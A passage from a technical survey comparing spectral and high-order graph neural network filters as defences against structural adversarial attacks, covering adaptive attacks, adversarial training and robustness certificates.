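which is −2(1 − α) at frequency 0 and has its highest positive value, ((1 + α)/2)², at μ = (3 − α)/2. For α below about 0.66, the factor at frequency 0 is therefore the largest in magnitude. Huang and colleagues used α = 0.5 for Cora, 0.55 for Citeseer and GitHub, and 0.2 for Polblogs and Cora-ML. On Cora, the filter multiplied frequency 0 by −1 and the middle by 0.5. For Film, a heterophilous network of actors, they used α = 2, which makes the filter low-pass.

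Multiplying out shows what the filter does instead:

αI − (1 − α)P − P²

At α = 0.5, two-step neighbours have twice the weight of direct neighbours, with the same sign, and the node's own features have the opposite sign. At α = 0 the filter is −(P + P²), which is mostly low-pass apart from its sign, although the paper calls this end of the range high-pass. Accuracy on Cora and Citeseer stayed stable for α between 0 and 0.7 when Metattack changed 10% of the edges. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that middle and high frequencies help resist attack, but the two-step term could explain the stability at least as well.

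Mid-GCN did well in these tests. With 25% of the edges changed, it reached 72.9% on Cora and 69.1% on Citeseer. The learned graph of Yang and colleagues, which was compared with the same GCN figures, reached 71.5% and 70.8%, so a fixed filter did about as well on these two datasets. On Polblogs, Mid-GCN reached only 64.7%, far below the learned graph's 83.0%.

Mid-GCN's gains do not carry over to all homophilous graphs. On the Computers network, Li and colleagues measured 81.1% for Mid-GCN before an attack and 67.8% after Metattack had changed 15% of the edges, compared with 89.2% and 76.5% for the GCN. They used default settings for all competitors, so tuning α might narrow the difference.

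### Fix-GCN: one and two steps, plus the original features

Khan and colleagues want to keep low frequencies. They start from the response

1 / ((1 + s)μ − sμ²)

with s between 0 and 1, which is high at low frequencies and falls as μ increases. Calculating the filtered features H directly would require inverting a large matrix. They therefore rewrite the filter as an equation that H has to satisfy:

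H = ((1 − s)P + sP²)H + X

One can try to solve this by iteration, inserting the current H on the right to obtain the next one. Each layer of Fix-GCN imitates one such step and adds weight matrices and a nonlinear function σ:

H′ = σ( ((1 − s)P + sP²)HW + XW̃ )

The second term is a residual link, which feeds the original features into every layer. With the recommended s = 0.2, the first power has 80% of the weight and the second has 20%.

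The derivation fails at frequency 0, where the formula divides by zero. Every graph has an eigenvector at frequency 0, so the matrix that defines the filter never has an inverse, and the filter does not exist for any graph. The iteration does not converge either. Multiplying by (1 − s)P + sP² leaves the component at frequency 0 unchanged, and each step then adds the original component again. Starting from H = X, the component is t + 1 times its original size after t steps. The features in citation networks always have a component at frequency 0, because word features are never negative and the eigenvector at frequency 0 is positive everywhere.

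Khan and colleagues prove that no eigenvalue of the propagation matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value and conclude that applying the matrix repeatedly cannot make the representations diverge. This does not follow, because each step also adds X, and convergence then requires every eigenvalue to be strictly below 1 in absolute value.

None of this stops the trained network from working, since it has only two layers and learns separate weights for each. But the network does not approximate the stated filter, so the filter's properties do not carry over. For example, lowering s makes the stated filter suppress high frequencies more strongly. In the trained layer, the neighbour term multiplies the component at frequency μ by (1 − μ)(1 − sμ), which is 2s − 1 at μ = 2. This factor is zero at s = 0.5, and lowering s further weakens the suppression, with the factor reaching −0.6 at s = 0.2.

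Fix-GCN has some of the best published results under Metattack. The table gives the accuracies in per cent that Khan and colleagues report with 25% of the edges changed:

| Network | GCN | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | Mid-GCN | Fix-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 |
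| GitHub | 72.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 80.4 | 82.8 |

The lead on Cora is much larger than the variation between runs, which is below one point for both Mid-GCN and Fix-GCN. On Pubmed, Fix-GCN and Pro-GNN perform equally well.

The GitHub results are not evidence of robustness, because the attack barely affected even the GCN. On this network of software developers who follow each other, the GCN scored 72.9% on the clean graph and 72.7% after the attack. Fix-GCN was 8.5 points ahead on the clean graph, and its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.8% under attack. Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's weak effect to the network's density, since the average node has about 45 neighbours. Another possible explanation is that some models assigned nearly every node to the larger of the two classes, since several unrelated models score 72.97% or 72.98% at various attack budgets.

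Most of the baseline results that Khan and colleagues report for Cora, Citeseer and GitHub match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. They put one figure in the wrong column, listing 85.39 ± 0.81 for Pro-GNN on clean Cora when Huang and colleagues report it for GPR-GNN. On Cora-ML, they give the same accuracies under attack as Huang and colleagues for the GCN and Mid-GCN, but 50.5% for Pro-GNN, where the earlier paper has 65.5%.

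Khan and colleagues credit the two-step neighbours and the residual link for the robustness, but the main gap in their evidence is that they did not test the network without the link. The link carries each node's own features along a path that edge changes cannot affect, like the separate handling of a node's own features that helped GraphSAGE and H2GCN. They varied s from 0.1 to 0.9 on the three citation networks, with 5% of the edges changed. Accuracy was highest at 0.2 and stable between 0.1 and 0.3, so a large weight on the second power did not help at this budget.

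### DeloopSGNN: walks that never revisit a node

Li and colleagues asked whether GCN-SVD and high powers are different defences. Any filter on a graph with N nodes can be written as a polynomial in the normalised adjacency matrix with at most N terms, because a polynomial with N terms can pass through any N points. GCN-SVD's sharp cut-off generally takes many terms to reproduce, so it is a high-order filter too.

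In the two triangles joined by a false edge, with self-loops, keeping only the two largest singular values gives weights similar to those in Â². The false edge has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.13 in Â², and the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 has a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.31. Both matrices also contain a weak link between nodes 1 and 4, which had no edge between them.

Li and colleagues compared GCN-SVD at rank 150 with a plain twelfth power followed by a linear classifier on Cora. When Metattack changed between 10% and 25% of the edges, the two methods had nearly identical accuracy, and both failed as defences. This is the most direct test of a high power under a strong attack, but it covers only one network and one power.

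It also does not show that the two filters are the same. Li and colleagues state that the filters converge as the rank falls to 1 and the power grows without limit. In that limit, both keep only frequency 0 and lose the class information, which is the end state of oversmoothing. At the settings tested, they differ considerably. If a component at μ = 0.2 is above the cut-off, it keeps 80% of its size under GCN-SVD, compared with 7% under the twelfth power.

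The DeloopSGNN paper argues that matrix powers count too many walks that revisit nodes. Such walks bring back information from close neighbours, and Metattack adds more of them by creating short cycles. The model therefore replaces the powers with matrices that count only walks without repeated nodes. The two-step matrix is A² with its diagonal set to zero. The three-step matrix also excludes walks that reach their endpoint early, leave it and come back. Exact formulas exist up to five steps, and the paper uses an approximation beyond that. The network normalises each matrix, multiplies it by the features and adds the results with learned weights, including one for the node itself. These matrices are generally not polynomials in P, so no single frequency response describes the filter.

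Removing repeated nodes also removes walks that return to their start, which always end in the right class. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. Without self-loops, the two triangles have 34 two-step walks, of which 8 (24%) cross between the triangles and 14 return to their start. Removing those 14 raises the share that cross to 40% (8 of 20). However, the false edge itself does disappear from the two-step matrix, because nodes 3 and 4 have no common neighbour.

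The table shows accuracies in per cent with 15% of the edges changed, the highest budget tested:

| Attack and network | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | Mid-GCN | DeloopSGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 66.6 | 68.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 55.8 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Metattack, Photo | 76.3 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 89.1 |
| Metattack, Computers | 76.5 | 66.5 | 73.9 | 67.8 | 84.4 |
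| Projected gradient, Cora | 75.2 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Projected gradient, Citeseer | 62.8 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| Projected gradient, Photo | 79.4 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| Projected gradient, Computers | 69.3 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 |

DeloopSGNN has the highest accuracy in 28 of 32 combinations of attack, network and budget, including clean graphs. Its lead is large on the two product networks, which have far more edges per node than the citation networks. On the citation networks under Metattack, simpler defences match or beat it at the highest budget, including GCN-SVD, which DeloopSGNN was meant to improve on.

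Li and colleagues test GPR-GNN on clean graphs but not under attack. GPR-GNN combines ordinary powers with learned weights in the same way, so testing it under attack would show whether removing repeated nodes helps. They also test attacks only up to 15% in this comparison, although they had followed the failure of the twelfth power up to 25%.

### DCQ-GNN: no more than two steps per layer

Yan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*, argue against high orders altogether. They regard polynomials of high degree as hard to train and sensitive to edge changes, and vary the curvature of quadratic filters instead. Their network, DCQ-GNN, runs several in parallel. With a learned cut-off c between 1 and 2 and a learned scale β, the main responses are:

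| Channel | Response |
|---|---|
| Low-pass, convex | β(1 − μ/c)² |
| Low-pass, concave | β(1 − μ²/c²) |
| High-pass, convex | βμ²/c² |
| High-pass, concave | β(2μ/c − μ²/c²) |
| Mid-pass | 4β(μ/c − μ²/c²) |
| All-pass | 1 |

The convex low-pass filter falls steeply at first, while the concave one stays high for longer. The all-pass channel is the node's own features. A gate then sets the weights of the low, middle, high and all-pass channels separately for each node. Each layer is limited to two steps, so five layers can still reach ten.

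Yan and colleagues prove that for any band of high frequencies, some quadratic filter suppresses the worst case in that band better than any linear filter. This proof supports using order two over order one, but it does not cover attacks. For attacks, they consider the filter I − P², which is also Mid-GCN's filter at α = 1. They claim that if a false neighbour sits in a cluster of similar nodes, the two-step term cancels what the false edge contributes in one step.

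But I − P² has no one-step term for its two-step term to cancel. Suppose every node has d neighbours, and the false neighbour and the nodes around it have the feature x. A GCN-style average P adds x/d to the target. The filter I − P² subtracts about the same amount, because the two-step walks through the false neighbour reach d nodes with weight 1/d² each. A filter such as I + P − P² would cancel the disturbance, but on a homophilous graph it would also cancel most of what genuine neighbours contribute.

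The only test under attack uses WikiCS, a homophilous network of Wikipedia articles, with 60% of the nodes labelled for training. The attack, DICE, deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. With 10% of the edges changed, DCQ-GNN's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.6%. BernNet and JacobiConv, which learn polynomials of higher degree, fell from about 83% to 71.9% and 69.7%, respectively, and the GCN fell from 82.0% to 60.6%.

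High-order filters were thus more robust than the GCN, and a bank of quadratic filters was more robust still. However, one network and a random attack are weak evidence for that ranking, and the GCN's loss of 6.3 points when only 1% of the edges changed is surprisingly large. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Metattack had to change more than 5% of Cora's edges to cause a loss that large. Yan and colleagues removed the channels and the gate one at a time, but only on clean graphs, so their results do not show how much the low order, the gate and the all-pass channel each contributed to robustness.

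### Do the results depend on the frequencies or on the order?

The simplest versions of these filters treat the spectrum in incompatible ways:

| Filter | μ = 0 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 1 | μ = 1.8 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD, cut-off 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −1 |
| Even power P² | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Mid-GCN, α = 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mid-GCN, α = 0.5 | −1 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
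| Fix-GCN's neighbour term, s = 0.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.60 |

The published accuracies don't show whether the middle of the spectrum is the only safe part or the part to discard. EvenNet should do badly in the first case and a pure mid-pass filter in the second, but the version of Mid-GCN that Huang and colleagues ran on Cora passes low frequencies more strongly than middle ones. All the successful filters pass a good part of the low frequencies, where homophilous graphs carry their class information.

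EvenNet, Mid-GCN at the settings used, Fix-GCN, DeloopSGNN and DCQ-GNN also all give a node's own features a separate term. The two filters that failed on Cora, GCN-SVD and the plain twelfth power, have no such term. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that GCN-SVD resisted Nettack much better with a separate term. However, Mid-GCN's accuracy stayed stable down to α = 0, where this term vanishes, which suggests that the term is not the whole explanation, at least at a budget of 10%.

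Only a few of the experiments change the order and little else. Comparing GPR-GNN with EvenNet isolates the effect of the odd powers, and removing them gains about one point under attack. Lei and colleagues also trained a version of the full polynomial with a penalty on the odd weights. On their synthetic graphs, it performed between the two in most cases where a model was transferred to the opposite kind of graph, so the odd powers do cause the failure there. But this doesn't show how high powers compare with low ones. Khan and colleagues varied s to compare one step with two, and one step mostly did better under a weak attack. Li and colleagues raised the number of powers in GPR-GNN from 5 to 100 on the unattacked Chameleon network, and the training loss barely fell.

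Differences in set-up affect the results more than any of these effects do. For GPR-GNN on Cora with 20% of the edges changed by Metattack, Lei and colleagues report 76.3% and Huang and colleagues 61.8%. With 15% of the edges changed, Mid-GCN reached 77.8% in its own paper and 72.9% in the test by Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also tuned α and the hidden layer size for Mid-GCN but kept the GCN at its original settings. None of these experiments varies only the filter's order under a strong attack while tuning the models equally and keeping the same term for a node's own features. Without such a test, Fix-GCN's 30-point lead over a GCN on Cora cannot be attributed to the second power in its filter.

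## Attacks that know the defence, and training against them

Most of the experiments so far tested defended models on graphs altered to mislead an undefended GCN. An adaptive attacker optimises the edge changes against the defended model itself and may need far fewer of them.

### Why attacks on an undefended model mislead

In the worked attack, the target and its three neighbours have the feature +1, and five inserted neighbours with −1 turn the mean negative. A defence might delete edges between nodes that share too few words. An attacker who does not know this may pick five neighbours, four of which fail the check. The mean of the remaining five values is then 0.6, and the defence looks strong. If the graph also contains five nodes with −1 that pass the check, an attacker who knows the rule picks those instead, and the mean falls to −0.11, as it would without the defence.

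High-order filters raise the same problem. As the worked attack showed, well-connected inserted nodes do the most harm after two rounds of averaging. An attacker therefore has reason to choose such nodes when targeting the two-round average, but not when targeting the one-round average.

*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the weakness to defences relying on one property of attack edges, such as heterophily or an effect on high frequencies. An attacker can constrain that property and search among the remaining edges. One alternative is to train a detector on adversarially generated edges instead of choosing a property by hand. But an attacker who knows the detector can treat it as another constraint, so the detector also needs testing against adaptive attacks.

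A good adaptive attack requires more than running a standard attack on the defended model. Gradient-based attacks rely on information about how the loss changes with each possible edge, and a defence step that deletes edges below a threshold hides this information. The attacker can omit the threshold while searching for edges to change, then restore it when measuring the damage.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

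Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues did this for seven defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked well-cited examples before running any experiments. Each defence needed a different adaptation:

| Defence | What it relies on | How the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Shared words between neighbours | Considered only edges that pass the filter |
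| GCN-SVD | Low-rank approximation of the graph | Favoured edges that survive the approximation |
| Pro-GNN | A learned graph | Left out the nuclear norm when computing gradients |
| GNNGuard | Similarity of neighbours in each layer | Removed the similarity threshold during the search |
| RGCN | Less weight on uncertain features | Used gradients directly |
| GRAND | Average of several powers of Â, with random removal of node features | Fixed the randomness and started from edges that misled Pro-GNN |
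| Soft-Median-GDC | PageRank diffusion and the Soft Median | Computed distances to all nodes, not only neighbours |

The researchers used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random splits each, and attacked both before and after training. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the edges. Attacks on single nodes could change up to twice as many edges as the target had, and the targets had between one and 25 neighbours. The researchers tuned every defence, and the GCN, for robustness without giving up clean accuracy. For each budget of edge changes, they kept the strongest attack they found.

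On average, adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Robustness here means the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, so the 40% is not a drop in percentage points of accuracy. For attacks on the whole test set, the measure includes only the area above the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the edges. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under adaptive attacks, and most of the others did about as well as the GCN.

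The comparison probably still overstates how robust the defences are relative to the GCN. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, so its limit is likely to be closer to its true robustness than the limits for the seven defences are to theirs.

### Low rank, similarity and diffusion

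GCN-SVD failed most severely. Its accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed. Nettack works poorly against it because the low-rank approximation removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each possible edge would survive:

Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2

Here P is the projection onto the dominant eigenvectors that the defence keeps. In a graph of two separate stars, each a hub with nine leaves, an approximation that keeps the four largest singular values gives a Pᵢᵢ of 1 for a hub and 1/9 for a leaf. A new edge has a weight of 1 between the hubs, 0.56 between a hub and a leaf of the other star, and 0.11 between two leaves. The successful attacks likewise connected nodes of very high degree.

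Attacks designed against GCN-SVD also changed the large singular values more than attacks on a plain GCN did, although GCN-SVD rests on the observation that attacks mainly affect the small ones. Even some effective attacks on the plain GCN changed the large ones. A defence that keeps the dominant components can therefore keep the attack's changes too. This result does not necessarily hold for powers of Â, because GCN-SVD approximates A before scaling it by degree, and hubs have more influence over the dominant eigenvectors of A than over those of Â.

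A first version of the attack broke Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour. The attack's edges that passed the filter joined nodes of different classes as often as the edges in attacks on a GCN did. On these graphs, enough pairs of papers share words but belong to different subjects for the attack to work. A similar filter for continuous features had the same weakness on a citation network of about 170,000 papers. It resisted a transferred attack but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive one.

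GNNGuard constrained the attacker more. Successful attacks on it connected nodes with very similar features, more often within the same class, and relied more on deleting edges. Yet unlike some other defences, it did not keep a clear advantage over the GCN.

GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, although a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. Both methods draw on nodes several steps away. GRAND gives equal weight to each power from Â⁰ to Âᴷ, so a node's own features have a weight of 1/(K + 1) before counting walks that return to it. Soft-Median-GDC uses PageRank with α = 0.15 and keeps the 64 largest weights in each row.

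This is evidence that a defence containing a high-order filter can resist an adaptive attack to some extent, but neither design isolates the filter's effect. GRAND also removes some nodes' features at random and trains the network to give similar predictions whichever nodes it picks, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the mean with a robust average. In Geisler and colleagues' earlier certificates, diffusion without the robust average added very little.

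Attacks designed for one defence also harmed others, but in 15 of 16 comparisons the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails this test is weak, but passing it shows little, because GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the graphs designed for GCN-SVD had been left out.

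### A larger benchmark with realistic attackers

Ngo and colleagues asked a different question: how do published attacks and defences compare when neither side knows the other's method? They tested seven attacks, including their simple baseline, on six graphs. They report 453,461 training runs, most of them to choose settings for the models. (Their breakdown adds up to about 432,600. One total also includes the number of settings, and another includes planned runs that they did not carry out.)

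Researchers usually follow Nettack in targeting some nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, some that it classifies with low confidence, and some random ones. These targets may include few nodes with many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. On the homophilous graphs, attacks on undefended networks succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. Results on the usual targets can therefore overstate how vulnerable a network is.

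Mujkanovic and colleagues found that degree made no difference to attacks on single nodes, but they let the attack budget grow with the node's degree. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes at any node, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

Model settings also affected how well attacks worked. Many earlier studies attacked networks with fixed settings, but an operator would normally tune the settings on validation data first. On Cora and Citeseer, tuning for clean accuracy generally made undefended networks easier to attack. For one combination of attack and network, the success rate differed by 15% on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made networks more robust.

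With one change per target on Cora, the projected-gradient attack PR-BCD misclassified 32.1% of the GCN's targets and 8.1% of GNNGuard's when it attacked after training. PR-BCD saves memory by considering only a random subset of node pairs at each step. The next table gives misclassification rates in per cent on the three homophilous graphs, averaged over all seven attacks:

| Model | One change | Five changes |
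|---|---|---|
| Undefended, average of four networks | 27.8 | 52.2 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Elastic GNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |

Even without adaptive attacks, RGCN was no better than the undefended networks, and Jaccard-GCN was only slightly better. GNNGuard was by far the best against attackers who did not know about it, but the adaptive tests show that a defender should not count on it against attackers who do.

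GRAND's results show that transferred attacks can be a poor measure of a high-order defence. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the strongest attack against GRAND was the simple baseline, which uses no gradients. The gradient-based attacks had optimised their edges for another network, and much of that optimisation evidently did not carry over. GRAND's average of 20.3% includes these poorly matched attacks, so we can infer little from it about what a determined attacker could achieve.

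Ngo and colleagues also let PR-BCD use the gradients of the defended models and found only marginal differences. They excluded attacks designed to get around each defence's central mechanism. Their result fits the experience of Mujkanovic and colleagues that gradients alone are often not enough to break a defence.

The choice of attack mattered even more on the heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon. With a single change after training, PR-BCD made the GCN misclassify 69.9% of target nodes on Squirrel, while Nettack, the strongest attack overall on the homophilous graphs, did so for 1.9%. A defence tested only with Nettack would look almost perfect on Squirrel even if it added no protection.

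On these two graphs, RUNG's misclassification rate stayed below 3% for every single-edge attack made after training. When the attacker changed the edge before training, the rate rose to between 6% and 21%. GNNGuard scored 0% on Chameleon, but only because it deleted every edge. The benchmark counts only targets that a model classified correctly before the attack, so a network that doesn't use the edges scores 0% however inaccurate it is.

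### Training against attacks

Another way to prepare for an adaptive attacker is to attack the network during training. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst graph an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the maximum over G′ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(G′)ᵢ, yᵢ)

Here G′ ranges over all graphs within the attack budget, and ℓ is the loss for labelled node i, whose label is yᵢ. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so each training step attacks the current network and then uses the altered graph to update the network's weights.

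Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that the earlier successes of adversarial training were partly an artefact of how it was evaluated. Xu and colleagues, among others, had trained on a graph that already contained the test nodes and then attacked that same graph. A defence can then store the clean graph and use it in place of any graph it receives later. Attacks then have no effect and clean accuracy doesn't fall, but the defence hasn't learned how to handle new nodes.

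Real networks can come close to this without storing the graph explicitly. The earlier studies trained an ordinary network, used it to predict labels for all the unlabelled nodes, and then trained the final network on those predictions. The predictions come from the clean graph and include the test nodes. On Cora, this step accounted for most of the robustness that Xu and colleagues had attributed to adversarial training. Without it, adversarial training could make a GCN less robust. A more flexible network trained with both steps became almost perfectly robust by memorising which features went with which predicted label.

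Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation. They trained with 20 labelled nodes per class and tested on 10% of all nodes. They attacked the trained network directly, so their attacks are adaptive.

### Letting training choose the filter

A GCN has little freedom to respond to the attacks it meets in training, because its filter is fixed. GPR-GNN first processes each node's features with an MLP, giving a matrix H, and then computes

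softmax( Σₖ γₖ Âᵏ H )

Training sets the coefficients γₖ as well as the weights of the MLP. ChebNetII does the same with Chebyshev polynomials of P, the adjacency matrix normalised without self-loops. These polynomials start with T₀ = I and T₁ = P and continue with Tₖ = 2P Tₖ₋₁ − Tₖ₋₂, so T₂ = 2P² − I. Both networks can represent the same kinds of polynomial, but ChebNetII's form for the coefficients makes a smooth response easier to learn.

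If self-loops are ignored, many of the fixed filters in the previous section are particular choices of these coefficients. EvenNet sets the odd ones to zero, and Mid-GCN with α = 0.5 uses 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for the first three. Adversarial training can therefore search among such designs for the one that best withstands the attacks used in training.

The answer depends on which attacks the designer permits. A budget of 5% of the edges on Cora-ML allows hundreds of changes, while most nodes have fewer than three neighbours, so an attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its degree, rounded down. It sorts the proposed changes by strength and accepts each one only if both endpoints and the graph as a whole have budget left.

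GPR-GNN switched from a low-pass to a high-pass filter when trained against PR-BCD, which does not limit the number of edge changes per node. On a small social network, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely. When trained against LR-BCD, it remained a low-pass filter but used more of the spectrum.

A small example suggests why a high-pass filter can help. Suppose a network adds a node's own feature to −0.1 times the average of its neighbours' features. If the node and its neighbours all have the feature +1, the result is 0.9. If an attacker lowers the neighbours' average to −0.5, the result rises to 1.05, so the attack strengthens the correct prediction. An adaptive attacker would instead add neighbours from the target's own class, but this would do little harm because the neighbours have so little weight. The drawback is that genuine neighbours no longer help the prediction either.

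Gosch and colleagues note that the filter learned against LR-BCD also conflicts with the stability theory of Gama and colleagues, which requires a flat response at high frequencies. The conflict is less surprising if relative perturbations, on which that theory depends, describe inserted edges poorly.

### How much accuracy the learned filters save

The table shows accuracies in per cent on Citeseer. The attack budget is 25% of half the sum of the targets' degrees, so for ten targets with four neighbours each, the attacker could make five changes in total.

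| Model | Trained against | No attack | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| APPNP | – | 72.2 | 48.3 | 40.2 |
| GPR-GNN | – | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | – | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 71.2 | 56.4 | 46.3 |
| ChebNetII | LR-BCD | 75.7 | 61.7 | 54.0 |
| GPR-GNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
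| GPR-GNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Without adversarial training, APPNP's fixed high-order filter is only two to three points better than the GCN under attack, and with adversarial training the two are practically equal. GPR-GNN gains about 15 points more than either, so the benefit comes from being able to change the filter, not from using information from more distant nodes.

GPR-GNN still uses the edges to some extent, because it loses 3.6 points to LR-BCD even after training against it. An MLP, which ignores them, would lose nothing to these attacks. Each version of GPR-GNN also does best against the attack it was trained against, so training against the wrong kind of attack loses a few points.

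The results for GAT, a network that learns a weight for each edge, show that even adaptive tests can overestimate robustness. After training against PR-BCD, GAT's accuracy was 59.8% under PR-BCD but only 55.6% under LR-BCD. PR-BCD can make every change that LR-BCD can, and others too, so the best possible PR-BCD attack would lower accuracy at least as much, and the PR-BCD search must have missed stronger attacks.

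The gains held on other graphs. Under LR-BCD with the same budget, the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 82.5% to 48.5%, while that of the adversarially trained GPR-GNN fell from 83.3% to 74.4%. On the heterophilous Squirrel graph, the GCN fell from 42.0% to 15.8% and GPR-GNN from 37.8% to 33.8%. GPR-GNN's clean accuracy on Squirrel was about four points lower than the GCN's.

The limit per node makes some of these figures look better than they would in practice. The limit is half the node's neighbours, rounded down, so LR-BCD can never add or delete an edge at a node with only one neighbour, and can affect that node only through changes further away. A real attacker with a fixed number of changes would find these nodes the easiest to attack.

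A more basic limit is that adversarial training needs a clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded it from their study partly for this reason. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the network learns to keep its predictions stable around the altered graph, which may reinforce the attack. Gosch and colleagues' results therefore cannot substitute for the tests that use Metattack, which alters the graph before training.

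The repeated attacks also add a lot of computation to training. Mafi and colleagues avoid them by using a formula for the worst change, but the formula applies to changes in features, and their theorem does not give a comparable one for changes in edges.

### Which high-order filters have faced an adaptive attack?

Together, the two studies cover GRAND, Soft-Median-GDC, APPNP, GPR-GNN and ChebNetII. They attacked GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC both before and after training, and the other three after training. APPNP, the one fixed filter without other protection, gained almost nothing. The filters that did better had a robust average, a special training method or learned coefficients.

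The results above for EvenNet, Mid-GCN, Fix-GCN, DeloopSGNN, DCQ-GNN and the learned graph of Yang and colleagues come from standard attacks or random changes, so they do not show how these methods would fare against attacks optimised against each method. Such a test would be fairly simple for the polynomial filters, because a gradient-based attack can differentiate through every power of the adjacency matrix. The learned graph would be harder to attack, because it shares the nuclear norm and alternating training that made Pro-GNN difficult to attack.

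### When ignoring an edge is a mistake

All these tests count a changed prediction as a failure. But *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* calls a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the best possible classifier would have changed its own.

In the earlier two-class example, the ideal classifier changes its prediction for a target with three neighbours after five insertions, or 167% of the target's degree. For a target with 19 neighbours, it changes its prediction after 21 insertions, or 111% of the degree.

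In this example, a network that fails at a budget of 100% has a real weakness, because the ideal classifier would still be right. At 200%, the ideal classifier would fail as well. Drawing on the same work, Gosch and colleagues say that making more changes to a node than it has neighbours usually alters its correct label. They found that attacks on the whole graph often do this. With a budget of 10% on Cora-ML, a notable number of the nodes that PR-BCD misclassified had received more changes than they had neighbours.

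This matters for training as well as testing. If the attacks used in training are allowed to replace entire neighbourhoods, the network learns that neighbours are uninformative, as GPR-GNN did on the small social network. Limiting the changes to half a node's degree keeps the attacks well within the range where the ideal classifier's prediction does not change, so the network can learn to resist a few false edges and still use the genuine ones.

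The argument is weaker for a citation network, where keeping the old prediction after a large attack is correct. But the graph neural network receives only the edges, so it cannot distinguish a paper whose neighbourhood was rewired by an attacker from one that really belongs among its new neighbours. If it ignores the edges in the first case, it will also ignore them in the second.

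## What can be guaranteed, and how much homophily it takes

A defence that survives every published attack may still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget, published or not, can change a given prediction. The main certificates for graph neural networks work best when most neighbours share a class, so they depend on the same homophily that attackers exploit.

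### What a certificate proves

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack changes a prediction with five edge flips and a certificate covers any two, the prediction is safe against two flips but not five, and whether it withstands three or four is unknown.

An exact certificate closes this gap because a successful attack exists whenever the proof fails. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) warn against comparing network designs with incomplete certificates, which may underestimate one network's robustness more than another's.

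A certificate covers only the kind of change it was built for, and a certified prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. An MLP trained on clean labels and features doesn't use edges, so edge changes can't alter its predictions. A certificate for a graph neural network is thus useful against structural attacks only if the network's certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's ordinary accuracy.

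### The worst-case margin of a PageRank filter

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) develops a certificate for networks such as APPNP that spread their predictions by personalised PageRank, a filter that uses walks of every length.

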